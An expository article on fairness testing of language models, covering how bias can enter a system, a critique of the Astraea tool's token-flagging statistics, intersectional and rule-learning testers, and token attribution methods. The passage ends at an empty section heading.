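# Tracing Biased Model Outputs to Input Words, and the Causes That Lie Elsewhere

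## Fairness violations and the places their causes can lie

Fairness testing checks whether software treats people, or texts about people, differently because of gender, race, religion or another social characteristic. A common test for programs that process language changes one word that marks a social group in a sentence and compares the two outputs. In *Astraea*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) built a tool that generates such sentences automatically from a grammar, and tried it on 18 language systems. One of these was Google's sentiment-analysis service, which scores the emotion in a text from negative to positive. It gave "The CEO feels enraged" a score of −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" a score of +0.6, although both sentences describe anger.

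That was in January 2021. In August 2023 Google previewed version 2 of the service with a new sentiment model, according to Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes*. The pair still illustrates the problem clearly. The two sentences differ in one word, so that word accounts for the difference between the scores, but the scores don't show why the earlier model responded to "cleaner" as it did.

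Language systems read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A sensitive token is one that marks a social group: a pronoun, a name, a religion or, in this case, an occupation. Two texts that differ only in their sensitive tokens form a counterfactual pair. A fairness violation occurs when a model's outputs fail a fairness condition that the tester has stated, most often by differing across such a pair.

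### Individual and group fairness

Testers have many conditions to choose from. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, describe seven in wide use and warn that some fairness definitions conflict, to the point where no system could meet them together. Soremekun and colleagues work with two. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar inputs:

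|f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ

Here f is the model, a and a′ are two texts that should count as alike for the task, and τ is a tolerance that the tester picks. The CEO pair has a gap of 1.3 and fails under any sensible tolerance, but other pairs are closer to the threshold. Soremekun and colleagues gave BERT, an older Google language model, the sentence "The doctor took a plane to … hometown" and had it fill in the missing word. It put 70.0% on "his" and 17.9% on "her". With "nurse" in place of "doctor", it put 18.2% on "his" and 69.1% on "her". The differences are 51.8 and 51.2 percentage points, both above the tolerance of 50 used for this example, so the pair counts as a violation. At a tolerance of 52, the same answers would pass.

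Group fairness compares rates across many texts:

Pr(f(a) = + | A = a) = Pr(f(b) = + | A = b)

Statistical parity, as Chen and colleagues call it, requires texts about group a and texts about group b to have the same probability of a given outcome, such as a positive score. Other group conditions compare error rates, such as the share of harmless comments about each group that a filter wrongly blocks. A difference between groups in any such aggregate rate is a group disparity.

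A model can satisfy either condition and fail the other. For example, a classifier might be tested on ten sentences, each with a "he" version and a "she" version, and mark as positive the "he" version of the first five and the "she" version of the last five. Both groups get five positives out of ten, so group fairness holds, but all ten pairs violate individual fairness. The opposite can happen with 100 real reviews of male staff, 60 of which contain praise, and 100 of female staff, 40 of which do. If a classifier responds only to praise, changing the pronouns in a review does not change its output, but its positive rates are 60% for men and 40% for women. A test suite containing only counterfactual pairs cannot reveal this disparity, because the classifier gives both versions of each pair the same output, which makes the two groups' positive rates equal.

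For their own group tests, Soremekun and colleagues replace exact equality with an outlier check. A group fails if its rate is far from the median of all the groups' rates, relative to the usual spread. This condition looks looser than equality, although they describe it as stricter. Three groups with rates of 40%, 50% and 60% would fail an equality test but pass the outlier check.

### How a model is built, and where bias can enter

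To build a text classifier, developers collect texts, have people label them, choose a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a network architecture, and train the network by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. A large language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which is called pre-training. In post-training, developers tune it towards answers that people prefer. They then put either kind of model into a product alongside other software.

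The cause can lie in the training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained to detect toxicity on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's held-out test set, then nearly six in ten of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a network can lower its error by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. This can happen even when the labels are correct. In Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching case, a toxicity model learned the same kind of association although the comments with identity terms were labeled correctly.

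The skew can have several origins. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) mentions the mix of people who write on a platform, the prejudices of the labellers and the way developers select comments for labelling, then measures the bias "regardless of the source". Word frequencies also do not always predict a model's output. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compares the gender choices of speech-translation models with their training data. In 221 of the 243 cases where one model chose a masculine form in Spanish, that form was the more common one for the term in training. However, none of the models closely followed the training data term by term. The data's masculine skew had some influence, through a broader tendency that does not show up in counts of individual terms.

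**Tokenizer.** Tokenizers split rare spellings into more tokens than common ones. In an example from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), "building" may be a single token while "buildin'" is three. Across seven tokenizers, African American Vernacular English averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than matched text in Standard American English. Yang then had nine models read the same reasoning problems character by character, which should have closed the accuracy gap between the dialects if the tokenizer were the only cause. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. This is evidence against the tokenizer as a cause when the model answers, but it leaves open the tokenizer's effect during training, because all nine models had been trained on text split by their ordinary tokenizers.

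A network's **architecture** can favour some inputs over others, even though it contains no information about people. Most current language models are transformers, in which a "causal mask" lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that, as layers are added, the mask biases attention towards the start of a text, whatever the words there. Relative position encodings, which give nearby tokens more weight, partly offset this bias. If a recruiter always pasted the men's CVs in first, the bias could lead the model to treat men and women differently.

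**Training.** The random seed determines details such as the order in which a network sees its examples. In one set of results from *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a classifier's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while a measure of group disparity ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar problem across six training runs of a speech model that differed only in seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the uncertainty interval from a single run. Two such models can treat the same recordings differently because of the seed alone.

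Post-training often relies on a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences and scores candidate answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models moderately disfavour texts in African American Language. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports racial and gender bias with every architecture tested, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data.

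Companies often quantize a finished model before deployment, storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them and found that an aggregate bias score can miss changes in individual responses. On one dataset, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased in cases where the aggregate score showed no significant change. An automated safety classifier judged those responses, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

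Words outside the user's message can also bias a model's output. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) placed the same demographic information either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds and users normally cannot see. All six commercial models they tested described social groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. A tester who edits only user messages would never vary this placement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists another deployment problem, using a model in a setting unlike the one its training data came from.

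Several of these causes can operate at once. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports an advantage for American English in training data, tokenizers and generated text. Yang also measured dialect gaps at every stage from tokenizer to final answer. A gap measured at one stage did not necessarily begin there, and Yang acknowledges that because the study trained no models, it cannot identify when the disparities entered them.

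Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that makes it violate the required fairness condition. They look for such bugs in the training data, the training program, the software libraries underneath it, the model and the ordinary software around the model. Most techniques in their survey examine only the model, and they knew of no work that tested the libraries or the surrounding software for fairness bugs.

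### Three claims inside "root cause"

A developer who asks for the root cause of the CEO result could get three different answers. The first is that, across many test pairs, those containing "cleaner" fail more often than the rest. The second is that "cleaner" changes this output, since replacing "CEO" with it moved the score by 1.3. The third is that something in the data, the tokenizer, the training or elsewhere made the model respond to "cleaner" in this way.

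A token can appear often in failed fairness tests without causing the failures. Suppose a classifier treats "he" and "she" differently only in long sentences, and the test suite uses "nurse" mostly in long sentences. A count of the words in failed tests will put "nurse" near the top, although replacing it with "doctor" would not change any output. Context can also reverse a word's apparent effect. When Yang had reward models score tokens one at a time, tokens found only in dialect texts scored higher than tokens found only in standard texts. In full reasoning problems, the models tended to score standard English higher for algorithm problems and AAVE higher for planning problems.

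A counterfactual pair is good evidence that a token changes an output, because the rest of the text stays fixed, but it doesn't show why the model responds to the token that way. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods, which score influence on an output, by whether they score input features, training examples or components inside the network. Methods for input features leave the finished model's parameters unchanged. The most direct method for a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that all these methods use the same few techniques and would benefit from a common framework. That may well be right about the mathematics, but a score for a word still measures something different from a score for a training example.

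Component methods find where in a trained network a response occurs. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) describes ROBIN, a tool that runs counterfactual pairs through a transformer and ranks its attention heads by how sensitive they are to the difference within each pair. Attention heads are the units that control how much each token draws on the others. A developer can use the ranking to choose which heads to inspect, but it doesn't identify what happened in training to make those heads sensitive.

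Each cause needs a different repair. If skewed data caused the cleaner's score, Google would have needed to rebalance the data. If the cause was an unlucky random seed, another training run might have been enough. If it was a rule in the surrounding software, retraining would not have helped.

### The scope of Astraea's diagnosis

Soremekun and colleagues define diagnosis as identifying the input tokens that "correlate with the violations". Their tool, Astraea, does this by looking for tokens with unusual violation rates. This kind of account is an input-space diagnosis, and the tokens it names are flagged tokens. The researchers acknowledge that Astraea can find a root cause only if the cause is "due to the input space". It cannot find causes in the dataset, the model architecture, the training policy or interactions with external software, which include most of the places where bias can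 enter a system.

In the same passage, the authors report that re-training on sentences built from the flagged tokens reduced violations. They take this to demonstrate that, for the tasks and systems they studied, the root causes do lie in the input space. This is hard to reconcile with the limits they have just set. "The cleaner feels enraged" is an ordinary English sentence with nothing wrong in it, so the defect must lie in the system that scored it. The repair also adds sentences to the training data, and the authors describe it as working at the "input space and dataset level". A fall in violations after such a repair fits a fault in the dataset at least as well as a fault in the input, and the authors say Astraea cannot diagnose causes in the dataset.

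## Counting the words that recur in violations

Astraea flags words by counting how often each one appears in failed tests. The method needs only a system's outputs, so Soremekun and colleagues could use it on Google's commercial service as well as on models they had trained themselves.

### Generating the tests

The tester writes a grammar, which is a set of rules for building sentences. Each rule lists the alternatives that can fill one slot. For example, the rule for occupations includes "The farmer" and "The CEO", and the rule for pronouns includes "He" and "She". Astraea picks alternatives at random, with equal probability, until it has a complete sentence. One result was "The farmer was passing by. He told the baker that the document was signed."

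The tester also marks one slot as sensitive. Astraea replaces only the word in that slot with another alternative, here "He" with "She", which produces a counterfactual pair. It runs both versions through the system and compares the outputs. The farmer sentences test coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person. AllenNLP, one of the systems tested, linked "He" to the farmer. In the other version it linked the farmer to the baker and left "She" out, so the pair counts as a violation. Astraea can detect this without the right answer because it only checks whether the two outputs match, but a system that makes the same mistake in both versions will pass.

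The researchers wrote four grammars, each with 87 to 237 words and phrases. A graduate student took 30 to 45 minutes to write the first one. The occupations came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the first names from the Social Security Administration.

Sentences built this way can be odd, and a system might fail on them only because they make little sense. To check, the researchers asked 205 people to rate sentences from 1 to 10 on how much sense they made. Astraea's sentences averaged 6.3, against 7.8 for handwritten sentences from Winogender, an existing test set for gender bias. Sentences from failed tests scored 6.5 and those from passed tests 6.1, which suggests that nonsense did not cause the failures. However, the comparison used only ten sentences of each kind.

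### From counts to flagged tokens

For every alternative in the grammar, Astraea keeps two counts: how many times it has used the token, and how many of those uses were in tests that failed. Dividing one by the other gives the token's error rate:

error rate = uses in violations / all uses

Astraea then compares the tokens that can fill the same slot, so it judges occupations against other occupations and verbs against other verbs. It takes the median of their error rates and measures how far each rate lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each token's anomaly index is its distance from the median error rate, with its sign, divided by the MAD:

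index = (error rate − median error rate) / MAD

Astraea flags a token if its index is above 2 or below −2, so it can flag a token for failing unusually rarely.

Suppose that a grammar has six occupations and that Astraea has used each of them in 100 tests, with these invented results:

| Occupation | Error rate | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 10% | 5 points | −1.25 |
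| Farmer | 12% | 3 points | −0.75 |
| Designer | 14% | 1 point | −0.25 |
| Clerk | 16% | 1 point | 0.25 |
| Nurse | 25% | 10 points | 2.5 |
| CEO | 60% | 45 points | 11.25 |

The median error rate is 15%, halfway between the designer's and the clerk's. The distances from that median, in ascending order, are 1, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 45 points, and their median, the MAD, is 4 points. The nurse's index is 10/4 = 2.5 and the CEO's is 45/4 = 11.25, so Astraea would flag both.

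The more familiar method measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. In this example it would miss the CEO, because the mean is 22.8% and the standard deviation is 18.9 points, which puts the CEO 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, just under a cut-off of 2. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that an extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so it looks less extreme than it is. An extreme value has little effect on the median and the MAD.

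Soremekun and colleagues tested NeuralCoref, a neural coreference system, with sentences such as "The CEO was talking. He/She asked the designer about horse racing." In 98% of the tests that contained "CEO", NeuralCoref linked the CEO to "He" but not to "She". The anomaly index for "CEO" was 6.5, while every other occupation had an index between −2 and 2. For example, a median error rate of 33% and a median absolute deviation of 10 points would produce that index and put the error rates for all the other occupations between 13% and 53%.

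These tests changed only the pronoun and kept "CEO" in both versions. The diagnosis therefore identifies a context in which NeuralCoref treats the pronouns differently. It could not have flagged "He" or "She", because both appear in every test, so their error rates are the same. Any slot with only two alternatives has a similar problem. If their error rates differ, the median is halfway between them, so their indices are always −1 and 1.

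### The random and directed phases

Astraea starts with a random phase, in which it is equally likely to select any alternative. It uses the results to make its diagnosis, then starts a directed phase, in which it selects tokens in proportion to their error rates. With the six invented occupations, the CEO's share of the selections would rise from one sixth to 60/137, or 44%.

Across 18 systems, the two phases produced 573,200 tests and 102,536 violations of individual fairness. The systems performed three tasks: coreference resolution, filling in a missing word, and sentiment analysis.

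| Task | Systems | Tests | Violations | Violation rate, random phase | Violation rate, directed phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 3 | 68,740 | 20,664 | 21.5% | 39.2% |
| Missing word | 4 | 137,562 | 39,205 | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Sentiment | 11 | 366,898 | 42,667 | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| All | 18 | 573,200 | 102,536 | 13.4% | 22.9% |

The directed phase found 54% more violations with 10% fewer tests. Soremekun and colleagues take this as a sign that Astraea had accurately learned which tokens induce errors. It is good evidence that the error rates are stable, since tokens that failed often in the first set of sentences kept failing in the second. But using high-error tokens more often raises the violation rate by itself. In the invented example, the random phase has a violation rate of 22.8%. If each occupation kept the same error rate, the directed phase would reach 35.9% because it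 uses the CEO and the nurse more. The increase would be the same whether "CEO" caused the failures or only appeared alongside the cause.

The researchers ran the missing-word tests at six tolerances, from 0.05 to 0.3, and added all six sets of results to the total, so the same pair can be counted more than once. A pair with a gap of 0.4 would count as six violations if Astraea generated it in every set. The failure rate also depended on the tolerance, falling from 56% at 0.05 to 12% at 0.3. Including only one of the six sets lowers the overall violation rate from 18% to between 14% and 17%, depending on the tolerance.

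Violation rates also depend on the test sentences. Google's sentiment service failed 12% of Astraea's tests and 11% of those from CheckList, an older tool that fills in sentence templates. A third tool, MT-NLP, which alters existing sentences, found 140 violations in 30,504 tests of the same service, or 0.5%. For two versions of the sentiment program TextBlob, CheckList had a higher rate than Astraea, 23% against 8%. These rates therefore don't measure the share of ordinary users' texts that a system treats unfairly.

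Randomness in sentence generation seems to matter much less. The overall violation rate had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point over ten runs of the gender tests on the coreference systems, but the list of flagged tokens could vary more from run to run.

### The missing scaling factor

Soremekun and colleagues justify the cut-off of 2 by arguing that, if the error rates follow a normal distribution, a token with an index beyond 2 has a more than 95% chance of being an outlier. The formula they print does not support this claim.

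In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the center. The MAD is the distance from the median that contains half of the values, so for normal data it comes to about 0.6745 standard deviations. Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the MAD by 1.4826. *LaRA* (2026), a paper on detecting contaminated training data in language models, gives the derivation:

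1.4826 ≈ 1/Φ⁻¹(0.75)

Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.6745, the point below which three quarters of the values in a standard normal distribution lie. After the correction, the MAD estimates the standard deviation. A cut-off of 2 then means two standard deviations, and about 5% of normally distributed values lie beyond it.

Astraea's printed formula lacks this factor. Without it, an index of 2 corresponds to 2 × 0.6745 = 1.35 standard deviations, and about 18% of normally distributed values lie beyond that. A cut-off of about 2.9 would flag only 5%. In the invented example, the factor would lower the nurse's index from 2.5 to 1.7, so Astraea would no longer flag the nurse. The CEO's index would fall from 11.25 to 7.6, still far above the cut-off.

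The omission could be a slip in the write-up. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same index, cut-off and 95% figure as a way to find tampered training data, but includes the factor. The formula is the same in the February 2021 and January 2022 versions of Soremekun and colleagues' paper, so the omission isn't a late misprint. The README for their released code points to the analysis scripts but gives no formula for the index, so it remains unclear whether the scripts apply the factor.

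Even with the factor, the 95% figure would be the share of ordinary values that fall inside the cut-off, not, as the authors take it, the chance that a flagged token is a real outlier. That chance depends on how many real outliers there are. If all the error rates came from a single normal distribution, there would be no outliers and every flag would be a false alarm.

To test group fairness, Soremekun and colleagues used 43 occupations and two versions each of BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT. They generated about 150 sentences per occupation, such as "The receptionist walked to … home", and averaged the probability that each model assigned to "his" and to "her" in the gap. They applied the anomaly index to these averages instead of to error rates. For the receptionist sentence, the index was −3.61 for "his" and 5.66 for "her".

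Each combination of model and pronoun had between two and seven flagged occupations. The four models and two pronouns gave 344 results in total, and 34 of them were beyond the cut-off, which is the basis for the paper's claim that about one in ten occupations shows a group fairness violation. If the 344 values were normally distributed, the formula as printed would flag about 61 of them and the corrected formula about 16. The observed 34 is therefore well below the number expected from ordinary variation if the scripts use the printed formula, but about twice the expected number if they use the corrected one.

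Real probabilities for "his" and "her" are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, so neither comparison is exact. Even so, the share of flagged occupations is weak evidence of how biased these models are. The extreme scores for individual occupations are more convincing. If the published indices lack the factor, correcting them gives 4.4 for "CEO" in NeuralCoref, and −2.4 and 3.8 for the receptionist, all still with absolute values above 2.

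### Why random sentences help

In ordinary text, a harmless word can have a high error rate because of the sentences it appears in, as "nurse" did in the earlier example of long sentences. If a system fails every test that mentions a CEO and no others, and 60 of 100 sentences about secretaries also mention a CEO, "secretary" will have an error rate of 60%.

Astraea's random phase largely prevents this. If each sentence contains two different occupations chosen at random from six, every other occupation appears with "CEO" in about one in five of its sentences. The secretary's error rate is then about 20%, like the baker's and the farmer's, and only "CEO" stands out. Random selection also makes a nurse as likely as a baker to appear in a long sentence.

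This is an advantage over counting words in customer message logs or collections of reviews. It also makes the order of the two phases important. A token's error rate is an average over the words that surround it, and the directed phase changes the mix of those words. Astraea makes its diagnosis before that phase, while the mix is still even.

Some words always appear together because the grammar links them. In one coreference grammar, "told" is always followed by "that" and a clause such as "the document was signed", while "asked" is followed by "about" and an activity such as swimming. If every sentence with "told" failed, "that" would have the same error rate, and more tests from that grammar could not separate their effects. The tester would have to write a new rule that uses one word without the other.

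### Violations that leave no unusual word

Because the index compares tokens with one another, it can miss a bias that affects all of them. If all six occupations had an error rate of 90%, none would be far from the median. Astraea would still report the violations, but its diagnosis would flag none of the occupations. The group test has the same weakness, since a model that gave "his" a probability of 90% for all 43 occupations would pass.

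A preliminary experiment by Soremekun and colleagues comes close to this situation. When they tried the singular "they" in their coreference tests, the systems produced no output for more than 90% of the sentences. With so many failures, hardly any occupation could stand out as worse than the rest, and the fault clearly has little to do with occupations. Because of these failures, the researchers left non-binary pronouns out of their main experiments.

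A token can also have a high index when its error rate is low. If six occupations had error rates of 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2%, 2.3%, 2.4% and 3.0%, the last would have an index of 5, although 97% of its tests passed. A high index shows only that a token is unusual, even if the problem is not serious, so developers should check the error rates as well as the list of flagged tokens.

The count can also miss an effect that depends on two words together. Suppose a system fails when "CEO" appears with "told" and when "baker" appears with "asked", but passes the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, each word has an error rate of 50%, so no single word stands out.

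Finally, Astraea can't flag a word that its grammar lacks, as its authors acknowledge. They did not evaluate age bias, for example, although a tester could add words such as "young" and "old". Even a word in the grammar may be tested little. The random phase used 98.7% of the words and phrases in the sentiment grammar, but only 16% of the possible pairs of sensitive terms (14,366 of 89,089). If a system treats two particular names differently, Astraea may have used both names many times without ever comparing them.

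### Changing two words at once

Two of the researchers who developed Astraea later worked on *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025). *HINTER* tested 18 language models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and BERT, for intersectional bias, which affects people because of two or more characteristics at once. The tool takes sentences from existing datasets, rather than generating them from a grammar, and replaces words using a dictionary of word pairs that the researchers extracted from 150,000 social media posts.

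For each original text, HINTER makes three new versions. One changes a word for the first characteristic, another changes a word for the second, and the third changes both. It then discards versions whose grammatical structure differs too much from the original, a check that cut the number of invalid tests by a factor of about ten. If a is the original text, a₁ and a₂ are the versions with one change and a₁₂ is the version with both, the bias is hidden when:

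f(a) = f(a₁) = f(a₂) ≠ f(a₁₂)

A tester who changed only one word at a time would see no violation in such a case. For example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review containing the phrases "people who make the world laugh" and "British moviegoers" as negative. It gave the same answer when only "British" was changed to "Pakistani" and when only "people" was changed to "trans women". With both changes, it classified the review as positive.

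Overall, 14.61% of the inputs that HINTER generated exposed an intersectional bias, and 16.62% of those biases were hidden, so one-word tests would have missed them. Hidden cases therefore made up about 2.4% of the generated inputs.

A hidden case can arise when the effects of two replacements add up, without any interaction between them. Suppose that a classifier labels a review positive when its internal score is above 0.5, and that the original scores 0.40. If each replacement adds 0.07, either one alone gives 0.47 and the label stays negative. Together they give 0.54 and the label changes, even though each replacement adds the same amount as it does alone. A tester could use the scores to distinguish this from a true interaction, but could not do so from the labels alone.

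Some replacements are questionable as well. Souani and colleagues changed "cute" to "manly" to test for bias about bodies, but in the review "cute" describes the film *The Aristocats*, so the change alters the reviewer's opinion of the film. A check of grammatical structure can't catch this, because both words are adjectives in the same position. Random grammars have their own problems with meaning, as the sensibility ratings showed, but the people who write them at least choose which slot a word can fill.

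Using real text does not undermine HINTER's individual comparisons, because only the replaced words change. Words that occur together would be a problem again only if someone used HINTER's results for a count like Astraea's. HINTER reports the failing texts and the replacements that triggered the failures, and the developer has to find any pattern in them.

### Learning rules from pairs

A decision tree can find such patterns when the inputs are rows of a table. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Remi, a tool for programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people from fixed attributes such as age, education and work experience. For each person in a dataset, Remi creates a counterpart with a different protected attribute, such as race or gender. It also adjusts any attribute that depends on the change, so if a man becomes a woman, "husband" becomes "wife".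 It then runs both versions through the program and labels the pair fair if the decisions match and unfair if they differ.

The next step is to train a decision tree on the labels. The tree divides the pairs by one attribute at a time to separate the fair ones from the unfair ones. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, and Remi keeps the rules that lead to mostly unfair pairs. Unlike a count of single words, such a rule can combine several conditions.

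A small hiring program illustrates this. It hires applicants whose college is ranked 5 or better (lower numbers are better), or whose years of experience minus their college's rank is more than −5. The program doesn't use ethnicity, but in the simulated population one ethnic group attends colleges with rank numbers that are 5 higher, so changing an applicant's ethnicity also changes the rank.

For most applicants, the unfair region follows directly from the code. Someone outside the disadvantaged group gets the job if experience minus rank is above −5. Their counterpart, whose rank number is 5 higher, gets it only if the original difference is above 0. Leaving aside applicants from the very best colleges, the two decisions differ when:

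−5 < experience − rank ≤ 0

Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 unfair pairs. The 97 rules it produced covered 98% of those pairs. One rule, for applicants with a college rank between about 14.6 and 17.3 and 12 to 14.8 years of experience, covered 301 pairs. For example, an applicant with a rank of 16 and 12.5 years of experience gets the job because the difference between experience and rank is −3.5, while a counterpart with the same experience and a rank of 21 has a difference of −8.5 and does not.

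The rules are correct but fragmented, because the unfair region is a diagonal band and a tree that tests one attribute at a time has to cover it with many small rectangles. A developer could read all 97 rules without noticing that one inequality explains nearly all of them. Akash and colleagues say that the rule above recovers the root cause of the discrimination, since it includes the path from ethnicity to college rank to the hiring decision. But the simulation already included the link between ethnicity and rank, and Remi used that link to create the counterparts, so it did not have to infer it from the program's decisions.

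Remi can also use its rules as guardrails, which block or change a decision when an applicant falls into an unfair region. In the hiring example, this reduced the number of unfair pairs from 2,250 to 2, while replacing the whole program with an ordinary decision tree trained on the counterparts raised it to 2,430. Across the programs with known logic, Remi located the true source of unfairness in more than 83% of cases. On neural networks, its guardrails cut discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. The results on programs with known logic are the better test of Remi's diagnoses, because the researchers could compare its rules with the code. A guardrail only has to cover the region where unfair decisions occur, so it can work equally well whatever caused them.

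Remi's method could extend to Astraea's tests, because a sentence generated from a grammar is like a table row with one column for each slot. A decision tree trained on the random phase could show, for example, that tests fail only when "CEO" and "told" appear together, whereas Astraea's count would give each word a high error rate separately. The tree could still miss the balanced case with "CEO" and "baker", because most decision trees choose one split at a time and no first split would better separate failing tests from passing ones. Ordinary text is harder because it has no fixed columns, so the tester would first have to decide which features of a sentence the rules can use.

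## Scoring each word's contribution to a model's output

Astraea flags a word by comparing failure rates, which requires many tests. An attribution score measures how much one token contributed to one output of a fixed model. A developer can compute it for a single text, such as a customer's comment that a toxicity filter wrongly blocked.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

A toy toxicity classifier starts each text at a score of 0.10, adds a fixed weight for each word and blocks any text that scores above 0.50. The weights are 0.30 for "Muslim", 0.05 for "drivers" and 0.15 for "complained". The harmless sentence "Muslim drivers complained" scores 0.60, so the classifier blocks it.

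Occlusion removes one token and measures how far the output falls:

occlusion score = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Removing "Muslim" lowers the sentence's score from 0.60 to 0.30, so the word's occlusion score is 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.05 for "drivers" and 0.15 for "complained". These scores equal the classifier's weights for the three words.

Occlusion works less well when words interact. Suppose the classifier adds another 0.10 whenever "Muslim" and "complained" appear together, which raises the sentence's score to 0.70. Removing "Muslim" now lowers the score by 0.40, and removing "complained" lowers it by 0.25. With 0.05 for "drivers", the three occlusion scores add up to 0.70, although the words raised the output by only 0.60 from its starting value, because occlusion counts the interaction twice.

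Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. They add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average the increase that each word brings. Three words have six orders. "Muslim" comes before "complained" in three of them and adds 0.30, and comes after it in the other three and adds 0.40, so its Shapley value is 0.35. "Complained" gets 0.20 and "drivers" 0.05, and the total is 0.60. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

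φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words. S contains s words, and the text contains n. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Without the interaction, "Muslim" adds 0.30 in all six orders, so its Shapley value equals its occlusion score. A 20-word text has more than a million sets of words, so tools such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample of those sets.

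### Gradient methods

Gradient methods leave every word in place and calculate how the output would respond to a small change in the input. This is possible because language models turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The three main versions are:

gradient = ∂f/∂xᵢ

input × gradient = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

integrated gradients = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between gradients and input × gradient with the formula C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, which predicts a person's capital from two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more capital in the second investment. But if someone puts $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, input × gradient gives 1,050 and 100, so most of the capital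 comes from the first.

A gradient measures the slope at only one point, so it can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, although x produces the whole output. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input. From a baseline of 0, the average slope is 1 and so is the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, suggests an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

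In the original toy classifier, with each word coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, all five methods give "Muslim" a score of 0.30. Real networks are not additive, so the methods give different scores.

An embedding has hundreds of entries or more, and a gradient method produces a score for each. Researchers usually combine these scores into one per token by taking their mean or their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two entries have scores of 3 and −3, their mean is 0 and their L2 norm is about 4.2. The L2 norm measures how strongly the output responds to a token, but not whether the token raises or lowers it.

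### What replaces the missing word

Occlusion and Shapley values need a rule for removing a word, and no rule is neutral. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the model may respond to the broken grammar. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a placeholder token, so "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a … hand". Placeholders suit BERT, which learned to fill them in during pre-training, better than a model that has never seen them. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) tries many sensible replacements and averages the outputs, weighting each by how likely the replacement is.

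The choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose the two most likely replacements for "Muslim" in the toy sentence are "Christian" (weight 0.10) and "angry" (weight 0.40), with equal probability. The new sentences score 0.40 and 0.70, an average of 0.55, so "Muslim" gets 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 instead of 0.30. Both scores are correct, but 0.30 is the word's effect relative to having no word there, while 0.05 is its effect relative to typical alternatives.

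Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on such a choice and that researchers should always report it. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. To account for this, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a token with others that have similar embeddings, collect many answers to the original and altered questions, and measure how far the two sets differ in meaning. The method needs no access to the model's internals. In one example, a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. However, the tokens nearest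 to a name may be other names from the same social group, in which case a low score would be weak evidence that the model treats different groups alike.

### Detecting biased predictions

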